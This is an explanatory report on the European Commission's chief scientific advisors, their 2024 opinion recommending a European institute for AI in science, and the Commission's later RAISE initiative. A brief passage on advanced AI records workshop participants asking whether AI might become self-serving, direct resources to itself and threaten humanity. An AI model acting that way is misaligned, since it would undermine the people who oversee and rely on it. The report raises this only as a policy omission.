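# The European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its advice on artificial intelligence

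## Who are the Chief Scientific Advisors, and how do they produce advice?

The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors is a panel of up to seven scientists who advise the European Commission, the executive of the European Union. The advisors come from different disciplines, keep their posts at universities and institutes, and write recommendations on questions from the Commission. Past subjects include glyphosate, car emissions, microplastics and cancer screening. The group publishes its full-length advice as scientific opinions. *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) was the fifteenth of these and proposed, among other things, a new European institute for AI in science.

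The group is part of the Scientific Advice Mechanism (SAM). SAPEA (Science Advice for Policy by European Academies), a consortium whose member networks represent about 110 academies, reviews the research on each question. A secretariat of five to eight Commission officials links the advisors, the academies and the Commission's departments. The advice goes to the College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership.

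### One adviser, then seven

Before the group existed, the Commission had a single chief scientific adviser. José Manuel Barroso, then President of the Commission, announced in 2009 that he wanted one, and he later appointed Anne Glover, a Scottish microbiologist. *The Evolution of Scientific Advice in EU Institutions* (Allegra, 2026) dates the appointment to 2010, but the Commission press release it cites is from 5 December 2011, so 2011 is the safer date.

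Glover had a wide brief, from advising the President directly to emergency planning, but few resources. Her brief also overlapped with the work of the research department and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, which led to friction. There were also public disputes over pesticides, endocrine disruptors and genetically modified organisms, in which the Commission distanced itself from her views. In July 2014 several NGOs called for the post to be abolished, arguing that it was opaque and gave one unaccountable person too much power. Jean-Claude Juncker's incoming Commission did not renew it. Scientists objected, and in 2015 Juncker announced the Scientific Advice Mechanism instead.

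The Commission created the group, then called the High Level Group of Scientific Advisors, by a decision of 16 October 2015. Vence's *EC Science Advisers Announced* reported the first seven names on 10 November. They included the mathematician Cédric Villani and Rolf-Dieter Heuer, the outgoing head of the particle physics laboratory CERN. Glover thought it looked like "a good group". Corporate Europe Observatory and Fondation Sciences Citoyennes, two campaign organisations that had criticised the old post, were warier. They pressed the Commission to explain how the group would work and reminded it of its stated intention to involve citizens in expert advice.

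A committee suited the Commission better than a lone adviser. As Allegra points out, the Commission already ran many high-level expert groups and could reuse their rules, and seven people are less likely than one to present an eccentric view or an industry's view as the state of the science.

### Mandate and members

The European Commission defined the group's mandate in *On the setting up of the High Level Group of Scientific Advisors* (2015), which it revised in 2018 and 2023. This founding decision limits the group to specific policy issues where independent advice is "critical" to EU policy or legislation and no existing body provides it. The advisors must also say how robust the evidence is and what its limits are. The decision does not oblige anyone to follow their advice. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has stated that the Commission decides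 how to take advice from expert groups of this kind into account.

Selection begins with an open call of at least four weeks, in which the research and science-policy community can nominate candidates. People from outside the EU are eligible. An independent Identification Committee helps Commission staff draw up a shortlist based on research standing, a spread of disciplines and experience of advising governments. The Commissioner for research then appoints members for up to three years and can renew their terms once, for a total of at most five years, or seven for the chair and deputy chair. Members receive 450 euros per full day and work up to 40 days a year, so an ordinary member can earn at most 18,000 euros a year.

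Every advisor signs a declaration of interests, and the Commission publishes it in a register. Outside experts who join the group's deliberations declare their interests too. The system came under scrutiny after a complaint about experts whom SAPEA had selected for the group's 2018 advice on pesticide authorisation. The Commission replied in its *Comments of the Commission on a request for information* (2019) that its staff check an expert's signed declaration against a CV and an internet search. It conceded that some declarations might be incomplete, as in any system that relies on people to report their own interests, but judged that none of the interests in the disputed case amounted to a conflict. The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry in April 2020, according to its *What's new* listing.

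Of the seven advisors serving at the time of the AI opinion, only Naomi Ellemers remains in the present group, whose term began on 16 May 2025 (EU Reporter, *Renewal of the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors*, 2025).

| Signed the 2024 opinion | Serving since May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nicole Grobert (chair), nanomaterials, Oxford | Adam Izdebski (chair), environmental history, Toruń |
| Nebojša Nakićenović (deputy chair), systems analysis, IIASA | Mangala Srinivas (deputy chair), cell biology and immunology, Wageningen |
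| Naomi Ellemers, social and behavioural sciences, Utrecht | Naomi Ellemers, social and behavioural sciences, Utrecht |
| Maarja Kruusmaa, biorobotics, Tallinn | Dimitra Simeonidou, high-performance networks, Bristol |
| Eric Lambin, geography and sustainability, Louvain and Stanford | Martin Kahanec, labour studies, Central European University and Bratislava |
| Alberto Melloni, history of Christianity, Modena/Reggio Emilia and Bologna | Rafał Łukasik, research and innovation management, Warsaw |
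| Eva Zažímalová, plant biology, Prague | Rémy Slama, environmental health, Paris |

Judging by these posts, Kruusmaa was the member closest to AI in 2024, and Simeonidou, who works on computer networks, is the closest now. Neither list includes a machine learning specialist. The group regards this as a strength. The Scientific Advice Mechanism's *About the Advisors* says that no seven people could cover every field, and that someone from outside a field can weigh its evidence without being distracted by their own opinions and priors. That is a fair point about bias, but having no AI researchers makes the advisors depend heavily on SAPEA, because they will find it hard to notice what a review of AI research has left out.

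### How a question becomes an opinion

The European Commission's *From questions to answers* (2019) divides the work into five steps: choosing a subject, defining the question, gathering evidence, drafting, and adopting the advice. The AI opinion went through all of them in under nine months.

Any Commissioner can ask for advice by writing to the Commissioner for research. The advisors can also propose a subject, but the Commission must turn the proposal into a request. Margrethe Vestager, the Executive Vice-President responsible for digital policy, requested the advice on AI in science in July 2023. She was also acting research commissioner at the time, so she was responsible for formulating the request as well.

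The secretariat then drafts a scoping paper on the question with the departments concerned, and the Commissioners' private offices review it. The advisors may ask for a different focus, wording or deadline, but the Commission has to agree. The research commissioner makes the final decision "in cooperation with the Advisors". The main question in the AI scoping paper, dated 4 July 2023, was how the Commission could "accelerate a responsible uptake of AI in science". *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (Verraes, 2023), a presentation for the Commission, lists the four areas to cover: what AI might do for scientific productivity, how it changes the scientific process, what skills and careers researchers will need, and what policies the Commission should adopt. The first area included risks, but the main question presupposed that faster uptake was the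 goal. The advisors agreed to work to the paper as it stood.

Once the question is settled, the advisors choose which of them will lead. Grobert, a materials scientist, and Melloni, a historian of Christianity, led the AI opinion, and Kruusmaa worked with them.

SAPEA normally gathers the evidence and picks its own experts. Academia Europaea's *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2023), a call for nominations from one of the consortium's members, shows how this worked. Academies had until 14 August 2023 to nominate experts. A selection committee appointed by SAPEA chose a small working group, which then chose the workshop participants. Nobody received a fee. Members of the working group had to declare their interests, but experts who only took part in a workshop did not. Anna Fabijańska of Lodz University of Technology and Andrea Emilio Rizzoli of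 the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Switzerland chaired the working group.

Four workshops ran between October 2023 and January 2024, and a specialist unit at Cardiff University produced rapid literature reviews to accompany them. SAPEA (2024) says in its evidence review report that it used these methods instead of a systematic review because time was short. The Commission had set a deadline of the first quarter of 2024, which limited how thorough the evidence could be.

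It is less clear whether the first workshop gathered evidence. Its 27 participants met in Brussels on 26 and 27 October to imagine what science with AI might look like in 2035. The advisors' opinion lists it among the workshops that gathered and synthesised scientific evidence. The workshop report, SAPEA's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), carries a disclaimer that it is not a review of evidence and had no part in the working group's evidence review. The disclaimer seems more accurate, because the participants spent the two days on informed speculation.

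The advisors draft the opinions. For the AI opinion, they also consulted experts in technology governance, the digital economy and innovation policy. In February 2024 they presented draft recommendations to a sounding board, a meeting of outside experts whom the advisors select and the Commission invites. They also discussed the evidence and its policy relevance with Commission officials. The guidelines require the advisors to present every draft to the relevant departments, which check that it answers the question and describes EU policy correctly.

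A stakeholder meeting followed in March. By then outsiders had little chance to change much, and the procedure is not really designed to let them. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that such meetings allow the advisors to inform stakeholders of their main findings.

Only the advisors adopt the text. They aim for consensus and note any dissent. The chair then sends the opinion to the research commissioner, who passes it to the other Commissioners, and the secretariat publishes it. All seven advisors endorsed the AI opinion, dated 27 March 2024. Vestager and Iliana Ivanova, by then research commissioner, received the recommendations in Brussels on 15 April 2024, according to acatech's *We need A new European institute for AI in science*. SAPEA released its evidence review report the same day, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *New evidence review report recommends accelerating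 responsible uptake of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

SAPEA had planned to publish that report at the end of February, but it came out 19 days after the date on the opinion that relies on it. The opinion quotes the report, so the advisors clearly had a version of it. Still, the sequence of evidence first and advice second is partly a simplification. Allegra describes the process as largely iterative, with many steps running in parallel.

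### How independent is the advice?

The Commission is involved in most of this process. Its research commissioner appoints the advisors and decides what question they will answer. Its research department houses the secretariat and manages the EU grant that pays for SAPEA. Under that grant, SAPEA must "disseminate and promote the work of the Group", according to its *Scientific Advice Mechanism Communications strategy 2022-2024*. The ties were closer than usual for the advice on AI in science, because the same department is responsible for research policy. The officials who supported the advisors worked for the part of the Commission most likely to run any research programme that the advice led to.

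Several safeguards counter this. Members serve in a personal capacity and have no employment contract with the Commission. According to slides by Tomellini (2021), the group elects its own chair, sets its own agenda and adopts its own rules of procedure. Departments may comment on a scoping paper only to correct facts or to keep it relevant to policy. The advisors can rely only on evidence that is publicly available by the time their advice is published, which lets outsiders check the reasoning. The guidelines also provide for publication of every opinion the group adopts, so a Commissioner who dislikes an opinion can ignore it but would struggle to keep it from the public.

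These rules do more to protect the advisors' freedom in answering a question than their freedom in choosing it. The seven advisors are tenured or senior researchers who earn a modest daily fee, so they have little to lose by writing something unwelcome. They have much less power to take up a subject that the Commission would prefer to avoid, or to reject the premise of a request. Their opinion on how to accelerate the use of AI in science attaches conditions to acceleration, but it was never likely to conclude that the Commission should slow down.

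Allegra doubts that complete separation would be desirable. Advice has to be relevant as well as independent, and advisors who never talk to officials may answer a question that nobody in government is asking. In this account, the secretariat helps balance these needs by finding out what policymakers want to know while shielding the advisors from them. SAPEA provides the evidence and the group makes the recommendations, which keeps the science visibly separate from the policy advice. Allegra concludes that this arrangement can "partially mitigate" the problem. Glover's experience lends the argument some support, since she was closer to the President than any of her successors and still lacked the staff and standing to make the position work. However, Allegra has worked at the Commission, and the paper is an institutional history. It explains why the design might protect independence but doesn't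 test whether the design changed any particular opinion.

The same paper is more critical of the system around the group. The EU has separate agencies for food safety, medicines, chemicals, the environment and disease control, each with its own experts and a narrow remit, and the Joint Research Centre works alongside them. None of these agencies can easily handle a question that spans several fields. The pandemic also exposed gaps between national systems, and in 2021 the Commission called the evidence from the early months "patchy, sometimes contradictory and often confusing". The Scientific Advice Mechanism exists partly to handle subjects that cross fields, such as AI in science, which involves research funding, computing, education and law. Allegra nevertheless finds that advice to the EU remains fragmented, and calls for closer links between the bodies and adequate resources for them.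 The group's own resources are modest. The Commission limits members to 40 days a year and the chair and deputy chair to 60 each, so a full panel can give at most 320 working days a year to all its subjects.

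## What did the 2024 opinion on AI in science recommend, and on what evidence?

The advisors recommended that the EU fund a new institute, the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), to give public researchers the computing power, data and training they need to use AI. They also proposed a funding body, the European AI in Science Council (EASC), to work alongside it. They had good evidence that public researchers lacked these resources, but much less evidence that such an institute would solve the problem.

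### The gap between companies and universities

The Commission had asked how to speed up the responsible use of AI in science, and the advisors point out in their opinion that the EU had "no dedicated, systemic policy" for it. Horizon Europe (the EU's research programme) and its predecessor had given over 1.7 billion euros to more than 1,000 projects that studied or used AI, but no policy connected them. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, exempts systems that serve only research.

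The advisors also worried about who controlled the technology. Universities released most of the significant machine learning systems until 2014. In 2022 companies released 32 and universities three, according to Stanford University figures in SAPEA's evidence review. SAPEA takes several other measures of the gap from Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson's *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023):

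- Industry spent about $340 billion on AI in 2021. The European Commission allocated $1.2 billion and US non-defence agencies $1.5 billion.
- Industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021.
- About 21% of AI PhD graduates from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% in 2020.
- Demand for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI, grew 25-fold on Canada's national research computing platform after 2013. In recent years the platform could meet only 20% of it.

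The spending figures overstate the gap, because they compare all of industry with two public funders and leave out Europe's national governments. SAPEA also cites an estimate that the public sector supplied 32% of AI investment in 2020, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of more than a hundred to one. The figures on graduates and chips describe North America and may not hold for Europe. Still, all the measures show industry ahead, and SAPEA has little doubt that it is.

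This matters for science because companies often keep their models closed. In 2020, for example, OpenAI offered its language model GPT-3 through an online service but did not release the model itself. Scientists who rely on such a model cannot inspect its code or training data, and neither can anyone checking their results. Companies may also neglect useful research that isn't profitable, such as work on the needs of poorer countries.

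SAPEA connects closed models to a wider problem with reproducing scientific results. It cites Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), who found more than 300 papers with errors from data leakage. This happens when flaws in how researchers collect or prepare data give a model information it would not have in real use, so that it looks more accurate than it is. Researchers can make this mistake as easily with open models as with closed ones, and more computing power won't prevent it, so they also need better training and standards.

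### What EDIRAS and EASC would do

The advisors wanted EDIRAS to provide five things:

- "massive" computing power;
- a sustainable cloud infrastructure;
- a repository of clean, responsibly collected datasets;
- access to "interdisciplinary talent";
- an advisory and skills unit to develop research standards for AI and train researchers.

All of these except the access to talent come from SAPEA, which had suggested that the Commission consider a "European AI super-centre". SAPEA had in mind a centre for cutting-edge AI research that scientists from other fields could also use. The advisors cite SAPEA's review in support of a facility for cutting-edge "AI-powered research", meaning research in any field that uses AI. They leave some room for research into AI itself, but not as the main purpose. The difference is easy to miss, and Research Professional News described the proposal as an institute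 for academic research "into artificial intelligence".

EDIRAS would serve scientists of every discipline at publicly funded, non-profit universities and institutes. The advisors did not list small companies among its main users, but wanted them to know about it and to get better access to public data. They asked the Commission to consider a policy on access for organisations from outside the EU that would take into account those organisations' commitment to fundamental rights. SAPEA was keener on foreign partners and singled out the UK and Switzerland for their advanced AI research.

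The opinion is less clear about how EDIRAS would fit with existing computing resources. EuroHPC, a partnership that runs supercomputers for the EU and participating countries, had eight machines in operation and two more on the way, according to SAPEA. Researchers could use them free of charge, but AI projects had to share time with other fields. In January 2024 the Commission had also proposed "AI factories" to give start-ups easier access. The advisors call EuroHPC the "computing power provider", but they also put computing power first on their list for EDIRAS. They don't explain whether the institute would buy its own machines or arrange time on EuroHPC's.

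The same uncertainty affects Europe's other shared research facilities, such as its data archives. The advisors say EDIRAS should complement, coordinate or "liaise" with existing bodies, but they also want it to embed "all aspects of AI systems" that these facilities manage. An archive embedded in EDIRAS might lose the control over its data and software that it would keep if it only liaised with the institute. The advisors wanted representatives of these facilities to help set up EDIRAS.

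EASC would fund laboratories and teams in all disciplines, including the humanities. The advisors wanted its funding to be flexible enough to respond quickly to developments abroad, nurture new ideas and help researchers with little experience of AI. They also hoped that dedicated funding would make a distributed institute more visible and cohesive. They proposed starting with awareness and support partly because they found that many scholars, including leading AI experts, barely knew how to get access to existing tools. The recommendations do not specify who would run EASC, how it would choose projects, or how it would differ from the European Research Council, which had already funded more than 1,000 projects involving AI.

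The recommendations also set no budget, legal form or timetable for either body. The only suggestion about funding is that the Commission match money from member states. Advisors can reasonably leave such details to officials, but without them the Commission could adopt the idea at almost any scale and still claim to have followed the advice.

### One centre or a network?

"CERN for AI" is a loose name for proposals to build large, publicly owned AI facilities. At CERN, scientists from many countries share equipment that none of them could afford alone. The advisors described EDIRAS as a distributed version of this idea.

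In a discussion at the end of the foresight workshop, some participants had sketched something more centralised, the "BRAIN Institute", short for Brussels AI Network. According to SAPEA's workshop report, the institute would have a central hub and specialised satellites across Europe, with researchers visiting for short or long periods. Participants thought that meeting in person helped people develop creative ideas. A secure central cloud would offer certified datasets, open models and shared GPUs, and the money would come from core funding, project grants and industry. The institute would mainly study AI itself, including why models produce the outputs they do.

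The advisors adopted the network but not the hub. They cited Rüland (2023) to argue that big science projects can take different forms, and that a project may need a single site if it depends on one physical instrument. AI has no equivalent of a particle accelerator, and scientists can use a computer remotely from another country. The advisors also rejected a "single flagship objective". They wanted EDIRAS to support researchers in any field, especially fields that make little use of AI, and to add new nodes as needs changed.

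Grobert, the group's chair, defended this choice in July 2024, after Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had set out her priorities for the next term. Grobert argued that a distributed model would avoid "some of the pitfalls of a single monolithic entity", European Interest (2024) reported, but did not identify those pitfalls in the statement.

The evidence that the advisors used supports much of the case for a central CERN for AI. If companies build far larger models than universities do, dividing public money among many sites will make it harder to catch up, because training a large model requires many chips working closely together. SAPEA also reports that some abilities of AI models, and some faults such as toxic language, emerge only at very large sizes. Public researchers who can't build models that large will struggle to study how these traits arise. A well-equipped centre might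 also attract people who would otherwise join a company. SAPEA suggested offering them time for ambitious research, away from teaching and the pressure to publish quickly.

SAPEA did not choose between the two models. It saw a tension between the value of a single facility and member states' interests in where facilities are located. Because earlier European science initiatives had "mixed success", it suggested that the Commission study what had made some of them work. The advisors chose a network anyway and did not mention such a study in their recommendations.

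Whether a network is the better choice depends on what the institute is for. It makes sense if the aim is to help thousands of scientists use AI in their own fields, because they need advice, data and moderate amounts of computing where they already work. It is less convincing as a way to reduce dependence on commercial models, since someone in the public sector would still have to build alternatives. The advisors recommended funding large AI models designed for science, but they listed this separately and did not make it the institute's mission.

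### Data, watermarks and peer review

The rest of the opinion is a long list of proposals, some only loosely related to AI in science, such as a ban on using children's data for commercial profiling. For research data, the advisors want common standards for recording how researchers collect and process it, and fair access to good datasets whatever a researcher's field or location. Public bodies could buy data from companies for research that has little commercial value. The EU could also collect strategic datasets, for example to help find substitutes for rare earth metals or to build models of more European languages.

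The advisors are inconsistent on watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-generated material. In one passage they ask the Commission to "consider enforcing" a watermark system, and in another they tell it to make watermarks mandatory. The first passage closely follows the wording of a suggestion in the workshop report, which was not presented as a review of evidence. SAPEA discusses research on watermarks but warns that people can abuse them by inserting a model's hidden signature into other text, a weakness the advisors don't address.

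The advisors also call for strict guidelines to limit the use of AI in peer review and in decisions on research grants. SAPEA offers some direct evidence for this. Kousha and Thelwall (2023) trained models to predict the quality scores that experts had given to thousands of articles in a UK assessment. The predictions were little better than guesswork in the arts, humanities and social sciences, and at most 75% accurate in the fields where they worked best. But the models relied on clues such as citation rates, titles and keywords, so the results are weak evidence of how well a newer language model would judge a paper after processing the full text. The advisors justify their limits mainly by pointing to "paper mills", businesses that produce fake research. Paper mills are a serious problem, but they have more to do with how papers are written than with peer review.

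The advisors propose European doctoral schools for research with AI, courses adapted to each discipline, and better conditions for AI specialists who stay in universities. They also want the EU to fund energy-efficient data centres and models that need less computing, and to support research on measuring AI's carbon emissions and water use.

### Misuse and advanced AI

The advisors recommended a European node to monitor the use of AI in research. It would report regularly on the benefits and the risks, including irreproducible results, misuse in scientific publishing, and the unfair appropriation of researchers' work. The Commission's new AI Office could help, but the advisors wanted monitoring specific to research.

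The advisors also want researchers to have tools to assess, monitor and report misuse. Their examples are bioweapon development, fraud, hacking, deepfakes and "aggressive military AI applications". They quote SAPEA's finding that researchers who develop AI know about these threats and watch for them to some extent, but lack guidelines. However, the advisors do not explain in the recommendation who would receive the reports or what would happen next.

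SAPEA had proposed an "AI for social protection" institute to track threats to safety, security, democracy and sustainable development. The institute could also have recommended restrictions on publishing dangerous research and supported talks on binding international limits on military AI. The advisors' node has a much narrower remit, which fits a request that was only about science.

The recommendations don't mention the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, although participants in the preparatory foresight workshop had asked whether AI might become self-serving, direct resources to itself and eventually threaten humanity's existence. The opinion describes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities across many tasks, as something that could speed up discovery. It mentions the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety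 from November 2023, only in its survey of policy elsewhere. The Commission's question partly explains the omission. Even so, EDIRAS would give many researchers access to very powerful computers, and the recommendations include no procedure for screening dangerous projects.

### How good was the evidence?

The case for faster uptake depends on AI making science more productive. The advisors think this is likely but acknowledge that "conclusive evidence is still lacking" and want the monitoring node to gather more. SAPEA also found no comprehensive studies of AI's effect on the science system as a whole.

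SAPEA collected examples of AI's successes in science, including a new family of antibiotics, faster weather forecasts, and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins. These show that AI can produce important results. But SAPEA deliberately selected "the most relevant and successful" uses and left out contested evidence, so the examples cannot show how much AI helps a typical scientist. SAPEA also reports that the share of physical science papers related to AI rose from less than 1% to 10% in three decades. This measures how many scientists use or study AI, and they could do so without becoming more productive.

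The evidence for the institute itself is weaker still. SAPEA did not review evaluations of similar policies and called its options "potentially valuable starting points" that needed further research. The advisors introduced EDIRAS with the words "Evidence suggests", which is too strong. The evidence showed that public researchers were short of computing power and open models, but not that a distributed institute would supply them better than a larger EuroHPC, more research grants or a single centre.

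The advisors' sources also stop in March 2024, and the advisors describe AI as "evolving very rapidly". Most of the figures on the gap between companies and universities date from 2020 to 2022, before what SAPEA calls the "breakout year" for generative AI in 2023, so they were already out of date when the Commission received them.

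## How did the Commission respond, and how closely does RAISE follow the advice?

The Commission responded with RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), a "virtual institute" that links existing laboratories, data and computers. The Commission launched a pilot in November 2025. RAISE is a network, as the advisors wanted, and shares many of their aims. But it has no computers of its own, and the Commission did not create the separate funding council that the advisors had proposed. The advisors can claim some credit for RAISE, but the Commission was already considering a CERN for AI in 2020.

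### From a research council to a virtual institute

On 18 July 2024, three months after the Commission received the opinion, Ursula von der Leyen set out her guidelines for a second term as its President in *Europe’s Choice* (von der Leyen, 2024). She promised to propose "a European AI Research Council where we can pool all of our resources" and compared the approach to CERN, but did not describe the council further. The promise is in the section on digital technology and productivity, just after her plans to help AI start-ups and industry, and not in the section on research.

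The advisors had proposed EDIRAS to pool resources and EASC to fund research. The name of von der Leyen's council was confusing because it resembled EASC's, although the council's job was more like that of EDIRAS.

She repeated the promise on 17 September in a mission letter to Henna Virkkunen, her nominee for Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, security and democracy. In it, she asked Virkkunen to "help set up" the council (European Commission, 2024). According to the Scientific Advice Mechanism's page on the opinion, the Commission returned to the idea in its Competitiveness Compass, an economic plan of January 2025.

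Officials worked out the details that year. Gomez's *Towards a European Strategy for AI in science* reports that an eight-week public consultation drew 166 responses, 73 of them with position papers, and that almost 600 people from the scientific community answered a separate questionnaire. CERN itself took part through a joint response with three other intergovernmental research organisations, EMBL, ESO and ILL, titled *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025). At that stage the planned strategy still had the subtitle "paving the way for a European AI research council". Setting up the council was also one of three topics for a joint programme of work with national governments, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Facilitating and accelerating the responsible use of AI in Science*.

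The Commission later cited the national ministers' Council conclusions of 23 May 2025 as evidence that member states agreed on the importance of AI in science and wanted a common European approach. The Commission needs their support because national governments provide about 90% of public research funding in the EU.

By 8 October the title no longer mentioned the research council. The European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) was "paving the way" for RAISE instead, and the Commission did not explain the change. Virkkunen and Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, launched the pilot at a summit in Copenhagen on 3 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025).

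### How RAISE works

RAISE has two parts. "AI in science" helps researchers in other fields use AI, while "science for AI" supports research on AI itself, including work to make systems safer and easier to explain. Unlike the advisors, the European Commission gives the two equal weight, because it expects progress in each to help the other. It points to Google DeepMind and a centre at the French research organisation CNRS as places that already combine them.

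Most of the work would take place in Networks of Excellence, each connecting leading laboratories in one field. In materials science, for example, laboratories would agree on shared research plans and exchange data in a standard form. They would also have access to automated laboratories and to foundation models, large AI models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. They could use these to design and make new materials for batteries or carbon capture. A separate network would link laboratories that work on advanced AI.

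RAISE won't buy its own computers, a question the advisors had left open. Its researchers will use the AI Factories, which are centres built around EuroHPC's new or upgraded supercomputers, and later the much larger AI gigafactories. The Commission expects the AI Factories to more than triple EuroHPC's computing capacity for AI. Selected EU-funded projects can already get priority on EuroHPC machines without further peer review.

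The plans for governance are less developed. A small secretariat coordinates the pilot. The Commission wants a structure that represents AI researchers, scientists who use AI, member states and companies, but it has not specified who will make the decisions. An academic advisory board is supposed to provide scientific guidance. The Commission planned to set it up by the end of 2025, but applications did not close until 4 September 2026.

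The pilot runs under the EU's current programmes, which end in 2027. The Commission wants to build a larger RAISE with member states and companies under the budget that starts in 2028. It will report on the strategy by the end of 2027, when many of the pilot's projects will have had little time to produce results.

### How much money is there?

The main figures describe very different things:

- **€107 million for the pilot.** This pays for calls for research proposals under Horizon Europe. The calls are new, but the money comes from the programme's existing budget of €93.5 billion.
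- **€75 million for talent.** This pays for Networks of Excellence and doctoral training. It is part of the pilot, so it does not come on top of the €107 million.
- **Up to €600 million for gigafactories.** The Commission is redirecting this from elsewhere in Horizon Europe. In return, it wants dedicated access for scientists, though start-ups will benefit too.
- **More than €3 billion a year for AI in Horizon Europe.** This is an aim for 2028 and covers all AI research, not just RAISE.

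Published figures for the pilot differ. The strategy gives its total as €108 million, which EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) rounds down. Science Business' *The EU's AI in science plan gets a mixed reception* (2025) lists four planned calls that add up to €120 million: €30 million for foundation models, €28 million for Networks of Excellence, €30 million for doctoral training and €32 million for laboratory automation. Those figures would give the talent networks €58 million, whereas the Commission's press release, as reposted by the transatlantic chamber of commerce EACCNY, gives €75 million. The work programme was not yet final, which may explain the differences.

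The pilot is small whichever total is right. Over two years, €107 million is about €54 million a year, or 8% of the roughly €700 million that Horizon Europe's 2025 work programme already included for AI in science. The Commission had also given more than €100 million to nine earlier networks of AI laboratories. RAISE will become a major source of research money only if the Commission meets its aim of doubling its spending, which requires the European Parliament and member states to agree to the next budget.

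### What had the pilot produced by December 2026?

The Commission has started to develop the two parts of RAISE. For research on AI itself, it published a 2026 call for a group of leading European AI institutions. Under the conditions in CORDIS's *Apply AI*, members should have their own legal structure, dedicated facilities and a significant number of teams working on AI. This favours established centres, whereas the advisors had particularly wanted to help researchers with little experience of AI.

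For scientists in other fields, the most visible results are online. In October 2026 RAISE opened a website where researchers can look for collaborators, data, computing power and expertise, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). RAISE also has a discussion forum, an observatory and several working groups. RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* describes a working group that deals with reproducibility, explainability and intellectual property. The advisors had concerns about all three.

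The Commission also asked companies and charities to contribute. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, Elsevier, Sanofi, Frontiers and the Novo Nordisk Foundation made the first pledges at a summit in Dublin. Contributors can offer AI models, computing time, software licences, data or training, and must show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests.

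This could help researchers sooner than grants will, but it is hard to reconcile with the advisors' wish to reduce dependence on companies. The Commission shares that concern and warns in its strategy that researchers who use private providers can become locked in to their products. Free access to a closed model does not reduce that risk, and could increase it if a laboratory builds its work around the model and the company later withdraws it.

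### How does RAISE compare with the advice?

| What the advisors wanted | What the Commission has done | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing:** "massive" computing power for the institute | Gives selected projects priority on EuroHPC machines and plans access to gigafactories | Changed |
| **Cloud:** a sustainable cloud infrastructure | Relies on the existing European Open Science Cloud, which links data repositories and services | Changed |
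| **Data:** a repository of clean, responsibly collected datasets | Plans "Data Labs" to clean and connect data from many sources, with no central repository | Changed |
| **Talent:** access to interdisciplinary talent | Funds Networks of Excellence, doctoral training and mobility | Adopted |
| **Skills unit:** one unit to set research standards and train scientists | Spreads training and guidance across several programmes | Changed |
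| **Funding council:** a separate body, EASC | Funds projects through Horizon Europe | Absent |
| **Monitoring node:** regular reports on benefits and risks | Plans indicators of AI use and a hub to evaluate scientific models by 2027 | Changed |
| **All disciplines:** support for every field, including the humanities | States the same aim, but the first networks cover materials, agriculture and the environment | Undecided |

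RAISE departs most clearly from the advice by leaving out the proposed funding council, EASC. Like the advisors, the Commission wants funding for AI in science to be "flexible, agile", but it chose Horizon Europe, which critics consider slow and rigid. The ERC (2026) announced a new evaluation panel on the fundamentals of AI after AI proposals grew to a large share of those in computer science. That panel will judge research on AI, so it doesn't replace EASC, which would have supported researchers in fields such as history or chemistry who want to start using AI.

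The Commission plans narrower monitoring than the advisors recommended. It intends to count things such as publications, important models and start-ups, which will show how quickly scientists are adopting AI but not the harms that the advisors also wanted to track. The hub may catch some unreliable models, but evaluating a model reveals little about how people use it. The Commission acknowledges in its strategy that people could misuse AI models built for biology, but its list of actions includes no specific measure against this and no equivalent of the reporting tools that the advisors requested.

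The Commission's priorities also differed from those of the Scientific Advice Mechanism, which wanted the EU to concentrate on fields with large amounts of data that are hard to interpret, such as personalised health, social cohesion and the green and digital transitions. The Commission chose advanced materials and biotechnology as its main examples, and justified them largely by their value to the economy and economic security. Supporting every discipline is harder to defend on those grounds. Scholars in the humanities may still benefit from the doctoral networks, which follow a model that lets applicants choose their own subjects.

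### What did researchers think of it?

Several people at the Copenhagen summit were unsure what RAISE was. Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist who co-writes an annual report on AI, told Science Business that he had attended three sessions about it and still had "no idea what it is in concrete terms". He also thought EU investments in AI were 10 to 100 times too small. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called RAISE "a process rather than a structure". He supported closer coordination but said some fields mainly need data, while others need computing power or people. The same objection applies to EDIRAS, which would have offered one package to everyone.

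Two other university associations were more positive. Kurt Deketelaere of the League of European Research Universities called the strategy "quite visionary", and Jan Palmowski of the Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities also supported it. Both said it would need much more money, or at least reliable money, after the pilot.

Others worried about the delay. Most of the calls were part of the 2026–27 work programme, so some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, added that researchers have to define Horizon Europe projects in detail at the start. Some projects running in 2025 dated from before the release of ChatGPT, and their teams had little freedom to change their plans.

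Commission officials answered some of this. Zaharieva said she wanted to let researchers change direction mid-project. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the research department, said RAISE was about "connecting the dots" between existing scientists and was never meant to be a new physical institute. Liviu Stirbat, who heads the department's unit for AI in science, said the Commission was looking beyond large language models and wanted to pursue the next generation of AI through a large "moonshot" project after 2028.

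These answers address flexibility and purpose better than speed. Preparing for the next generation of AI also depends on predicting correctly what it will be, which is harder when funding is slow. Russo's claim that the US and China lack a strategy for AI in science is also doubtful, since the Commission's own strategy lists both among the countries that have launched national initiatives in the field.

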